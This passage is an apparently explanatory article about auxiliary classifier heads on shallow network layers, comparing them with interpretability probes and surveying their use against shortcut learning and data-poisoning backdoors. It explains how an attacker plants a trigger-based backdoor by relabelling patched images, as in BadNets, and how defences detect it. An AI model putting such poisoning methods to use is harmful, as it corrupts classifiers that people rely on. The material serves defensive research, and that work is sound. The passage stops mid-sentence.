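# Auxiliary classifier heads on shallow layers as training-time supervisors and monitors

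## Networks, classification heads, shortcuts and poisoned data

An auxiliary classifier head is a small extra classifier attached to an intermediate layer of a neural network during training. Computer-vision researchers introduced it in 2014 to make deep networks easier to train. Later work also uses it to detect things in the training data that the network should not learn. Some of these are shortcuts, features that happen to accompany the right answer in the training data but that nobody wanted the network to rely on. Others are backdoors, which an attacker plants by tampering with the data.

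### A bird classifier, layer by layer

Take a network that sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. The photograph goes in as a long list of pixel values, and two probabilities come out. In between sits a stack of layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by a table of weights, adds an offset to each result and applies a simple non-linear function. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write this as

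$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

where $a_0$ is the photograph, $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the weights and offsets of layer $i$, and $\phi$ is the non-linear function. The numbers $a_i$ are the layer's activations. After training the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every photograph. Shallow layers are the ones near the input. In image networks they mostly respond to edges and patches of colour, which deeper layers combine into shapes.

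A classification head turns activations into an answer. Dive into Deep Learning's *Multi-Branch Networks (GoogLeNet)* divides an image network into a stem that takes in the data, a body that processes it and a head that makes the prediction. The head at the very end, whose output people use after training, is the main head. In its simplest form it is one more layer, which computes a score $z_k$ for each class $k$, followed by the softmax function, which converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

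$$p(k) = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

If a photograph scores 1 for waterbird and 0 for landbird, softmax gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27.

Training compares these probabilities with the photograph's label, usually by computing the cross-entropy loss. For a single correct label, this loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on that label. The loss on this photograph is −ln 0.73, about 0.31, if the label is "waterbird", and −ln 0.27, about 1.31, if it is "landbird". The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training moves every weight a small step in the direction opposite to its slope, then repeats the process on the next batch of photographs, many thousands of times.

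*Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015) gives the gradient with respect to the scores as $p(k) - q(k)$, where $q(k)$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest. The slope at the waterbird score is therefore −0.27 if the label is "waterbird" and 0.73 if it is "landbird". A photograph that the network already classifies correctly and confidently has almost no further effect on the weights. Backpropagation computes the rest of the gradient by working back from these slopes towards the input, multiplying by new factors at every layer, so the gradient that reaches the shallowest layers has been through the most multiplications.

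### Water in the background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset for this classifier. It places photographed birds on new backgrounds, with waterbirds mostly on water and landbirds mostly on land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The background is a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where the correlation breaks. Waterbirds on land and landbirds on water form the minority groups, where the background points to the wrong label.

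Average accuracy hides this kind of failure because minority groups are small. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, reveals it. If a classifier correctly labels 885 of 900 birds on their usual backgrounds, 35 of 50 landbirds on water and 30 of 50 waterbirds on land, its average accuracy is 95% (950 of 1,000), but its worst-group accuracy is 60% (30 of 50).

Those figures are invented, but the real ones are close. The network that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the ordinary way reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images and 60.0% on its worst group. On the training images it scored 100% in every group, so the training record gave no hint of trouble. A shorter run is more revealing. When they stopped after a small fixed number of passes through the data, average test accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, and even on the training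 images it was only 7.1%. At that stage the network was something close to a background detector, and it fitted the exceptions later. (The exceptions are also rare, which by itself would make a network slow to fit them, so the experiment does not isolate how easy the background is to learn.)

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, starts from the fact that images and labels don't determine how to solve the task. Water and beaks both help lower the loss, and training tends to favour whichever feature is easier to learn or less noisy, so a network can settle on the background. Once the background alone gives the right class a probability of 0.95 for most photographs, the gradient formula gives a slope of only 0.05 at the score, and the network learns little more about beaks from those photographs.

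The same survey describes two complications for detecting shortcuts automatically. First, networks sometimes learn a spurious feature even when it is no easier to learn than the intended one, so a method that looks for easily learned features will miss those cases. Second, whether a feature counts as a shortcut depends on the task. Someone classifying habitats, for example, would want the network to use the water and ignore the bird. A detector can identify a feature that the network learned early, but whoever set the task has to decide whether that feature is unwanted.

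### A patch in the corner

Suppose an attacker pastes a small yellow square into the corner of a few hundred landbird photographs, labels them "waterbird" and adds them to the training set. Each of these photographs is a poisoned example, and the square is the trigger. If the attack works, the trained network has a backdoor, which means it handles ordinary photographs normally but classifies any bird with a yellow square as a waterbird. In clean-label poisoning, a stealthier variant, the attacker adds the trigger but leaves the correct label in place.

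Two numbers describe the result. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly, so 940 correct out of 1,000 ordinary photographs is 94%. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's label. If we add the square to 200 landbird images from the test set and the model labels 190 of them as waterbirds, the rate is 95%. The attacker wants both numbers to be high, because a drop in clean accuracy would reveal the attack.

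Gu and colleagues trained networks with backdoors that would have passed a test on clean images alone. In one experiment, they poisoned a set of handwritten digits so that a small bright mark in the corner raised a digit's label by one. The network mislabelled more than 99% of the marked digits as intended, while its error on clean digits was 0.48%, against 0.50% for a network without the backdoor. In another, a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note caused the network to classify 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% without the backdoor. They then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

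An auxiliary head doesn't help against an attacker who runs the whole training process, as the attacker in that paper did, but it can help when an honest party trains the network on data that someone else may have altered.

The yellow square and the water play much the same role in training, because each is an easily learned feature that predicts the training label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* therefore treats triggers as spurious features that an adversary has added to the input. Because of this similarity, there is reason to hope that one method could deal with both kinds of feature.

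The water shortcut in Waterbirds arises by accident from ordinary photographs, whereas an attacker plants a trigger deliberately. A test set with enough waterbirds on land will expose the shortcut, but an attacker keeps the trigger secret and can pick one that a known defence handles badly. The two cases also differ in which examples deserve attention. In Waterbirds, most photographs fit the easy feature and are sound, and the few that contradict it are the most valuable. In a poisoned set, the few photographs that fit the easy feature are the bad ones. So if a small classifier has learned the easy feature and little else, it makes sense to give more weight to the examples it gets wrong in the first case, and to distrust the ones it gets right most easily in the second.

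### Heads as a training aid

The first auxiliary heads were meant to counter vanishing gradients, not shortcuts or poisoned data. If most of the factors multiplied in backpropagation are smaller than one, their product shrinks towards zero by the time it reaches the shallow layers, which then hardly train. Two groups independently proposed the same remedy in September 2014. *Deeply-Supervised Nets* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2014) put a classifier on every hidden layer and added each classifier's loss, called a companion objective, to the loss at the output. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) attached two heads to the middle of GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network that won that year's ImageNet contest in recognising 1,000 kinds of object. Each head was a small network with a pooling step, a convolution (a layer that slides the same small filters across the image)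 and a layer of 1,024 units, and it predicted the same 1,000 classes as the main head. The team discarded both heads after training.

The general name for the technique is deep supervision. *A Comprehensive Review on Deep Supervision* (2022) separates it from multi-task training, in which a network has several losses for different purposes at its final layer. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Deeply-supervised Knowledge Synergy*, give the combined loss in a form that covers both 2014 designs. In slightly simplified notation it is

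$$L = L_{\text{main}} + \sum_{l} \alpha_l L_l$$

where $L_{\text{main}}$ is the cross-entropy loss of the main head, $L_l$ is the loss of the head on layer $l$ against the same labels, and $\alpha_l$ sets how much that head counts. GoogLeNet used 0.3 for both of its heads. Lee and colleagues removed a head's term whenever it fell below a threshold, and they could also shrink the weights over the course of training, so that by the end the network was serving the main head alone.

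Wang, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Training Deeper Convolutional Networks with Deep Supervision*, added a single auxiliary head to a network with eight convolutional layers. They ran the network for a few steps, looked for where the average gradient dropped below $10^{-7}$, and attached the head there, after layer four. Layers one to four are then the trunk, which the main and auxiliary heads share. The main loss alone trains the later layers, the auxiliary loss alone trains the auxiliary head, and both train the trunk. This makes the auxiliary head coupled; a detached head would train on the trunk's activations without altering them. The weight on the auxiliary loss started at 0.3 and decayed. With the auxiliary head removed for testing, top-1 error on ImageNet was 33.8%, against 34.7% for the same architecture trained without the head. The two networks also started from different initial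 weights, so the head may not account for the whole difference.

The 2015 Inception paper reported evidence against the explanation that side heads help by getting gradients to the shallow layers. Szegedy and colleagues found that networks with and without a side head trained almost identically until late in training, when the one with the head did slightly better. Removing the lower of GoogLeNet's two heads did no harm. If the heads worked by getting gradients to the shallow layers, the benefit should have appeared early and the lower head should have mattered more. Szegedy and colleagues argued instead that the heads act as regularisers, constraints that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. Their evidence was that the main head did better when the side branch included batch normalisation (a rescaling of activations) or dropout (random deletion of activations during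 training), both of which they regarded as regularisers. This evidence is suggestive at best, and weaker than the evidence against the gradient explanation. Lee and colleagues had already described their companion objective as a kind of feature regularisation.

Better architectures and normalisation then dealt with vanishing gradients without auxiliary heads, and by 2019, according to Sun and colleagues, modern image classifiers rarely used them. In their tests on ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, simple heads lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.17 percentage points, while more elaborate heads raised it by 0.60. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) argue in *Contrastive Deep Supervision* that shallow layers tend to learn colours and edges, but a coupled head pushes them towards class labels instead. Yet in their own ResNet-18 results on ImageNet, ordinary deep supervision scored slightly above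 the baseline, at 69.54% against 69.21%, so the damage is not inevitable and probably depends on how the head is built. Coupling a head to a shallow layer for safety carries the same risk.

Some networks keep using their auxiliary heads after training. In an early-exit design, a shallow head can classify easy photographs, and only the hard ones go through the full network, which saves computation. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, a talk looking back on their 2014 paper, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2025) list early exit among the benefits of deep supervision.

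In the 2014 paper, Lee and colleagues also observed that a classifier's performance on a hidden layer's activations can serve as a proxy for the quality of the features there, and they used that signal to push the features closer to the labels. The later uses depend on this idea. On Waterbirds, however, or on a training set with yellow squares in it, a shallow head that reaches high accuracy within the first few passes through the data may be relying on the water or the square. If shortcuts do appear first in shallow layers, engineers can use such a head to monitor what the network is learning, and use its predictions or gradients to steer the trunk towards other features.

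## How an auxiliary head differs from a probe

Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, also attach small classifiers to intermediate layers. They call these classifiers probes and use them to measure what a layer's activations contain. In a diagram, a probe and an auxiliary head can look exactly alike, and one definition covers both. Write $h_k(x)$ for the activations of layer $k$ when the input is $x$. A probe or an auxiliary head is a classifier

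$$g: h_k(x) \mapsto \hat{z}$$

that predicts some property $z$ of the input from those activations alone. In Waterbirds, $z$ could be the type of bird or the background. In a poisoned dataset it could be the presence of a yellow square. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used the simplest form:

$$g(h_k) = \text{softmax}(W h_k + b)$$

The classifier is a one-layer main head, with weights $W$ and offsets $b$, moved to an earlier layer. A probe differs from an auxiliary head in how people train the classifier and what they use it for.

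### Gradients, timing, labels and use

The biggest difference is whether the classifier's loss changes the trunk. Let $\theta$ be the trunk's weights, $\eta$ the size of a training step and $\nabla_\theta L$ the gradient of a loss $L$ with respect to those weights. With a coupled head, each training step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{main}} + \alpha \nabla_\theta L_{\text{aux}})$$

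where $\alpha$ sets how much the head's loss counts. With a detached head, the second gradient is missing. Alain and Bengio's probes are detached, and they compare them to thermometers that take the temperature in many places at once. In code, the usual tool is a stop-gradient operation, which passes the activations to the classifier unchanged but makes backpropagation treat them as constants. Alain and Bengio suggest drawing it as a diode, the electrical component that lets current through in one direction only.

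Detaching a head doesn't stop it from influencing the trunk, because its predictions can still decide how much each training example counts. If $v_i$ is a weight computed from the head's prediction on example $i$, each step becomes

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \sum_i v_i \nabla_\theta L_{\text{main},i}$$

No gradient flows from the head into the trunk here, but the head still changes the trunk. Alain and Bengio required that a probe not influence the model at all, so a detached head is not automatically a probe.

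Researchers can train a probe during the network's training or afterward. Training it afterward often takes less computation. For a finished 50-layer network, Alain and Bengio computed the activations once and saved them to disk, which let them train probes on about 6,000 examples a second instead of about 100. An auxiliary head must be trained during the network's training because its purpose is to change the result, so its input activations keep shifting while it learns.

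An auxiliary head normally learns the task's own labels, because those come with the training set, whereas a probe can learn any property that someone has labelled. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, a probe trained on background labels directly measures how well a layer encodes the background, but a head trained on bird labels may be relying on anything that predicts them. *Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation* (Tiwari, Sivasubramanian and colleagues, 2023) gives group counts in which the background contradicts the bird in 240 of 4,795 training photographs. A head that read only the background would therefore score 95.0% on the bird labels, and that score alone wouldn't show whether the head was reading the background or the bird.

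Finally, a probe's output normally goes to a researcher, while an auxiliary head's output or loss goes back into training. Some classifiers fall between the two. In *Input-specific Attention Subnetworks for Adversarial Detection*, Biju, Sriram and colleagues (2022) froze a trained language model and fitted a classifier to every layer except the last, to help detect inputs altered to make the model err. A separate detector used the classes these classifiers predicted and the number of times the prediction changed from layer to layer. The classifiers are probes by the gradient test, because the model was frozen, but they work as monitors. The detector was right 80–90% of the time across ten tasks, though it also used two other sets of features, so its accuracy is only partly due to the layer classifiers.

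Four methods from 2023 and 2024 use auxiliary heads to counter shortcuts or backdoors. Tiwari and colleagues use early readouts, which are predictions from a shallow head, and give more weight to examples that the head gets confidently wrong. In *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, Tiwari and Shenoy (2023) use a head to find easily learned features and then remove them from the trunk. In *Setting the Trap*, Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) let a "honeypot" classifier learn the backdoor so that the main head can ignore the poisoned examples. In E2ABL, from *End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), a second head sorts the training examples and helps to relabel suspect ones.

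| Classifier | Do gradients enter the trunk? | When does it train? | Which labels does it learn? | What is its output for? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep supervision | Yes | With the network | Task labels | Its loss helps to train the trunk |
| Linear probes of Alain and Bengio | No | With the network or afterwards | Task labels, though others are possible | Researchers read it |
| Early readouts of Tiwari and colleagues | No; the algorithm trains only the head | At intervals during the network's training | Task labels | It sets the weight of each example |
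| Feature sieve of Tiwari and Shenoy | Not while the head learns; yes while it removes features | With the network, with pauses | Task labels | It identifies features to remove from the trunk |
| Honeypot of Tang and colleagues | Not specified | Alone first, then with the main head | Training labels, including the attacker's | It sets the weight of each example |
| E2ABL's second head | Not specified, but probably yes | Alone first, then with the main head | All training labels, then those of suspect examples | It sorts and helps to relabel examples |

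The feature sieve alternates between the two modes. While its head learns the labels, Tiwari and Shenoy block the gradient from reaching the trunk, so that the head uses existing features without reinforcing them. At regular intervals they freeze the head and update the layers below it to push the head's output towards equal probabilities for every class. A head's gradient can therefore also make the trunk less useful to that head. Alain and Bengio had wondered in their closing discussion what would happen if training discouraged some layers from being useful to linear classifiers, and noted that such classifiers would no longer be non-invasive probes.

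The two "not specified" entries leave anyone reimplementing either method to choose whether the head's gradient reaches the shared layers. Tang and colleagues give a gradient formula for the honeypot's own weights but don't mention a stop-gradient. Jiang and colleagues stress that the second head shares its shallow layers with the main network and that the two learn in step, which suggests a coupled head, but they don't state it. A single training step is enough to show how much depends on this choice.

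### One training step, coupled and detached

Suppose that the trunk produces a single number,

$$h = w_s s + w_c c$$

where $c$ is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and $s$ is 1 if the photograph has a yellow square and 0 otherwise. The weights start at $w_s = 0.1$ and $w_c = 0.5$, so the trunk responds mainly to the bird. The head outputs $a \cdot h$ with $a = 1$, and a positive output means "waterbird". To keep the arithmetic short, leave out the main head and use half the squared error as the loss:

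$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(ah - t)^2$$

Now comes a poisoned example, a landbird with a yellow square that the attacker has labelled "waterbird". It has $s = 1$, $c = -1$ and target $t = 1$. The trunk gives $h = 0.1 - 0.5 = -0.4$, so the output is −0.4 and the error, $ah - t$, is −1.4. The three slopes are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_s} = -1.4 \cdot a \cdot s = -1.4$$

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_c} = -1.4 \cdot a \cdot c = 1.4$$

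$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = -1.4 \cdot h = 0.56$$

A step of size 0.5 subtracts half of each slope from its weight. With a coupled head, the step makes all three changes, and with a detached head it makes only the last.

| | $w_s$ | $w_c$ | $a$ | Output on the poisoned landbird | Output on an ordinary waterbird |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| After a coupled step | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.72 | 0.72 | −0.144 |
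| After a detached step | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.72 | −0.288 | 0.36 |

After one coupled step, the trunk responds strongly to the square, and its response to the bird is reversed. The output on the poisoned photograph is close to the attacker's label, and the head now classifies an ordinary waterbird as a landbird. The detached step leaves the trunk unchanged and only makes the head's predictions less confident.

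The example exaggerates the effect, because the step is large and nothing opposes it. In real training, thousands of ordinary photographs would soon push $w_c$ back up. They would not change $w_s$, because an ordinary photograph has $s = 0$, which makes the slope at $w_s$ zero. Only poisoned photographs move that weight. The main head learns from the same poisoned labels, so it would raise $w_s$ too. A coupled auxiliary head adds to that pressure by acting directly on the shallow layers.

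Detaching the head also has a drawback. The detached head gives a landbird with a square ($h = -0.4$) and a landbird without one ($h = -0.5$) outputs of the same sign for any value of $a$, so it can't learn the trigger. A real layer has thousands of activations, some of which may already respond to yellow squares, and a detached head can use those. But it can only use features that the random starting weights or the rest of the training have already made readable. A coupled head is probably more sensitive, but it may strengthen the feature it is supposed to detect.

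### What a probe's accuracy shows

A probe's accuracy shows how easily a classifier of its kind can decode a property from a layer, and only indirectly how much information about that property the layer contains. Alain and Bengio attached linear probes to ResNet-50, a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. The probes' error fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. Each layer computes its activations from the layers before it, so the deeper layers couldn't add information about the photograph. They put the remaining information into a form that a linear classifier could use.

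A good probe score doesn't necessarily reflect anything the network has learned. In a small network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that untrained layers with random weights reduced a linear probe's test error from 8% to 2%. Probing results therefore need a baseline from an untrained network.

The probe may also do the learning itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this on ELMo, a language model whose activations researchers were then probing for grammar. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word appeared, so "run" might always count as a preposition. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to memorise each word's tag. They defined selectivity as the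 probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. On a second task, linking each word to the word it depends on, the same kind of probe scored 92.3% on the real version and 93.0% on the random one, so its high accuracy on the real version is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity on the tags to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout and early stopping, two common ways to restrain a classifier, didn't reliably improve selectivity.

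Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe on both tasks.

That explanation points to a weakness in the method, since accuracy on the control task would depend partly on the activations and not only on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after its own probe scored 74.48% on a random-tag task. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, that score made it the least selective of the probes compared, but other tests pointed to the opposite. Control tasks are still standard, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, presents selectivity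 as the check on whether a high score reflects the activations or the probe.

Even a selective probe does not show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. Belinkov (2021), in the survey *Probing Classifiers*, calls this a main limitation of the method. Researchers train the network and the probe for different tasks, and nothing in the procedure connects the probe's result to the network's answers. Belinkov describes experiments that trained networks on data where a linguistic property was the same in every example, and so useless for the task. Probes could still predict the property from the networks' activations.

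Finding out whether a network uses a property requires intervening on the network. Belinkov reports that Elazar and colleagues erased properties such as parts of speech from a language model's activations by repeatedly training linear probes and removing the directions the probes relied on. Properties that had been easy to decode sometimes mattered little for the model's predictions. By contrast, when Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe's gradients to adjust a language model's activations, the model did better on sentences that test whether verbs agree with their subjects. So probes sometimes find features that a network uses and sometimes don't, and a probe's accuracy alone isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

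Tiwari and Shenoy trained a network on composites of a handwritten digit and a photograph, where 0 always came with a car and 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to classify the image. After ordinary training, using random photographs at test time did not change accuracy, but using random digits reduced it to chance. The network's predictions depended only on the digits, yet a linear classifier could still distinguish cars from trucks, to some extent, using the activations of the network's earlier layers.

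### Which of these cautions apply to auxiliary heads

Memorisation is a bigger danger for auxiliary heads than for probes. Alain and Bengio kept their probes linear, but the honeypot contains a whole transformer layer (the building block of modern language models) and E2ABL's second head has two convolutional layers and a fully connected one. Researchers also use these heads on the same examples they were trained on, whereas they normally score a probe on examples it has not seen. A head large enough to memorise its training set will eventually fit even the waterbirds on land, and its mistakes will then no longer be informative. The usual protection against this is short training, but Hewitt and Liang's result on early stopping is a reason not to rely on it blindly, though memorising a vocabulary differs from fitting a few rare exceptions.

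Control tasks can be adapted to this setting. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a language model's written-out reasoning will work when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising their position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. The real probes beat those trained on shuffled labels in all 50 cases. Their AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction, was higher by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another.

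The equivalent for Waterbirds would be to shuffle the bird labels among photographs with the same background. This keeps the link between label and background but removes the one between label and bird. If a head does no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, it is probably relying on the background. The test needs background labels, which a defender usually lacks, but it would be a sensible check on a benchmark before anyone trusts the method elsewhere.

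An auxiliary head can decode features that the main head doesn't use, and how much this matters depends on the auxiliary head's purpose. A defender who wants to flag poisoned photographs can mostly ignore the difference, because a yellow square is suspicious whether or not the main head has learned to respond to it. The difference matters more to someone who wants to remove a shortcut from the trunk, because the auxiliary head may find a feature that the main head ignores, as with the cars and trucks. Removing that feature would not help and might do harm.

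Belinkov also points out that a probe can only test for properties that someone has thought of and labelled. This restriction largely doesn't apply to auxiliary heads, since they learn from the task labels and may pick up a shortcut that nobody suspected. But the person running the training then has to work out which feature the head has picked up.

### When the head changes the layer it reads

A coupled head can change the trunk it measures, which makes its accuracy hard to interpret. If its accuracy rises during training, the trunk may have been learning an easy feature anyway, or the head's own gradients may have put the feature there.

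Coupling can also damage what the later layers receive. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*, studied an extreme case. They divided ResNet-32, a 32-layer image network, into modules, put a classifier at the end of each one and trained each module on its own classifier's loss alone. No gradients crossed from one module to another, so the early layers got no signal from the end of the network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, test error rose with every further division:

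| Number of modules | 1 (ordinary training) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 7.37% | 10.30% | 16.07% | 21.19% | 24.59% |

Wang and colleagues froze the networks and fitted a linear classifier to each layer. After the first module or so, the classes were much easier to separate than at the same depth in the ordinary network. The later modules added very little, while the ordinary network kept improving and overtook them. Judging the training by the accuracy of a shallow head would therefore have favored the worse network.

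Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the early modules had discarded information. They estimated how much each layer retained about the image by training a decoder to reconstruct the image from the layer's activations, and how much it retained about the label by training a new convolutional network on the same activations. In the ordinary network, information about the image declined gradually with depth, while information about the label stayed level. In the divided networks, both collapsed within the first few modules. A shallow module can extract only some of the features that predict the label. Its loss doesn't reward preserving the rest, and later layers can't recover them.

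These are indirect estimates, since a decoder can fail to find information that is there. But Wang and colleagues also tested the explanation by adding a loss term that rewards each module for keeping enough information to reconstruct the image, and most of the damage disappeared. The modified training came close to the accuracy of ordinary training while using less than 40% of the memory. When they reduced the term's weight towards zero, performance fell sharply.

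Deep supervision is much milder than this, because the main head's gradients still reach the trunk and train it to produce features useful to the later layers. Wang and colleagues note that their result seems to conflict with earlier work on deep supervision. The main head's gradients probably explain the difference. If so, the damage is a matter of degree, and the trunk comes closer to the divided networks when the auxiliary loss is larger relative to the main loss or acts on a shallower layer.

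On Waterbirds or a poisoned dataset, the features that a shallow module extracts most easily may be shortcuts. A strongly coupled head could then make the trunk represent water or yellow squares at the expense of beaks and feathers, even as the head's own accuracy rose. To check for this, engineers can train the network again without the head and fit a new probe to the same layer of both networks. If the shortcut is much easier to decode in the network trained with the head, the head caused part of the shortcut learning it appeared to detect.

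## Are shortcuts learned in shallow layers?

A shallow head can catch a shortcut only if it learns the shortcut before the real task, or instead of it. Methods that use such heads assume this happens, and that assumption combines three claims: shortcuts are simpler than the task (simplicity), networks learn them earlier in training (timing), and a small classifier can read them from layers near the input (depth). *Beyond Distribution Shift* (Murali, Puli and colleagues, 2023) starts from nearly the same premises and conjectures that watching what the shallow layers learn early in training can reveal harmful shortcuts.

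None of these claims implies the next. A yellow square is a simple feature, but if only five photographs in 5,000 have one, it adds little to the gradient and the network may learn it late. A feature the network learns early may still be hard to read from a shallow layer. Backpropagation updates every layer at every step, so even in its first passes through the data, a network can learn a feature that takes ten layers to compute.

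### Are shortcuts simpler than the task?

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. If every waterbird has a value above zero and every landbird a value below, the boundary needs only one piece, a threshold at zero. If the two classes alternate in five bands along the feature's range, it needs four.

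In one study, researchers trained networks on data that contained a simple feature, which separates the classes with one threshold, and banded features, which need several. They then shuffled one kind of feature at a time among the test examples. Shuffling the simple feature reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all the banded features changed nothing, even when there were 249 of them. The result was the same on images that combined a digit and a photograph, like those of Tiwari and Shenoy. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. This tendency to rely on the simplest feature is called simplicity bias.

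The bias can reduce accuracy. In one experiment, the simple feature was noisy and could predict only 95% of labels, while each banded feature could predict all of them. Networks of six sizes scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on test data, and their accuracy again fell to chance when the noisy feature was shuffled. With the noisy feature removed from the data, networks of the same sizes scored 100%.

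A small calculation shows how this can happen. Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1, equally often. Feature $A$ always equals $y$. Feature $B$ is 0 when $y = 1$, and when $y = -1$ it is 1 half the time and −1 the other half. Either feature determines the label exactly. With small random starting weights, a network behaves almost like a linear model, and the first push on a feature's weight is roughly proportional to the average of $y$ times the feature:

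$$\overline{yA} = 1, \qquad \overline{yB} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1)(0) + \tfrac{1}{4}(-1)(1) + \tfrac{1}{4}(-1)(-1) = 0$$

The weight on $A$ grows at once, while the weight on $B$ barely changes. By the time the network could use $B$ in a non-linear way, $A$ has already removed most of the error. Shah and colleagues proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer. With $d$ inputs, the weights on the simple feature end up roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as those on the banded one.

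These findings concern what networks do when a simple feature is available. They don't establish that real shortcuts are simple, which Shah and colleagues offer as a hypothesis. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such demonstrations use partly synthetic data because "feature" has no general definition. When an image combines a digit and a photograph, for example, the experimenter decides in advance which half is simple.

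Murali and colleagues measured difficulty instead of stipulating it. Their measure is prediction depth, which Baldock and colleagues introduced in 2021. At each layer, a nearest-neighbour classifier gives an example the commonest label among the stored examples whose activations are most similar. If $f_k(x)$ is its answer at layer $k$, then

$$PD(x) = \min\{k : f_k(x) = f_i(x) \text{ for all } i > k\}$$

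If the answers at layers 1 to 6 are landbird, waterbird, landbird, waterbird, waterbird and waterbird, the prediction depth is 4. A low average prediction depth over a dataset means that most of the network's answers stop changing in the early layers.

They then built two-class composites in which both halves predicted the label perfectly, trained a ResNet-18 on each and blanked out the half that served as the shortcut:

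| Shortcut half (average depth) | Intended half (average depth) | Accuracy with both halves | Accuracy with the shortcut blanked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (6.8) | Clothing (3.9) | 99.12% | 98.95% |
| Digits (2.2) | Clothing (3.9) | 99.95% | 50.75% |
| Photographs (6.8) | Japanese characters (5) | 98.91% | 98.30% |
| Digits (2.2) | Japanese characters (5) | 99.97% | 50.48% |
| Photographs (6.8) | Digits (2.2) | 99.74% | 99.5% |
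| Japanese characters with a white patch (1.1) | Digits (2.2) | 99.97% | 68.78% |

The network ignored the shortcut when it was harder than the intended feature, and usually learned only the shortcut when it was easier. (The last row is an average over four runs, with a standard deviation of 20 points.) So the simplicity claim holds up well for harmful shortcuts in these composites, partly because the harder shortcuts did no harm.

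How easy a feature is to learn also depends on the network. Murali and colleagues describe a dataset of odd and even digits with a white patch in the bottom left corner for one class and the bottom right for the other. A fully connected network learns to classify the images by the position of the patch. A Deep Sets network processes pieces of the image separately and combines them without regard to position, so it can't tell the two corners apart and can't use the patch as a shortcut.

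This reasoning doesn't apply to most backdoors. In the composites, a network could ignore a difficult shortcut because the other half of the image also predicted the label. But when a photograph of a landbird is given a yellow square and the label "waterbird", the bird itself predicts the wrong label, so the network can lower its loss on that photograph only by learning the trigger or memorising the image. It may therefore learn a trigger that is harder to learn than the task. Clean-label poisoning is closer to the composites because the trigger competes with other features that predict the label.

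### Do networks learn them earlier?

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity*, worked out how fast a two-layer network picks up a shortcut. The analysis underlies Spare, their method for separating groups of examples early in training and resampling them. They treat each input as the sum of a core feature $v_c$ (the bird), a spurious feature $v_s$ (the background) and noise. Early in training, the contributions of the two features to the output after $t$ steps are approximately

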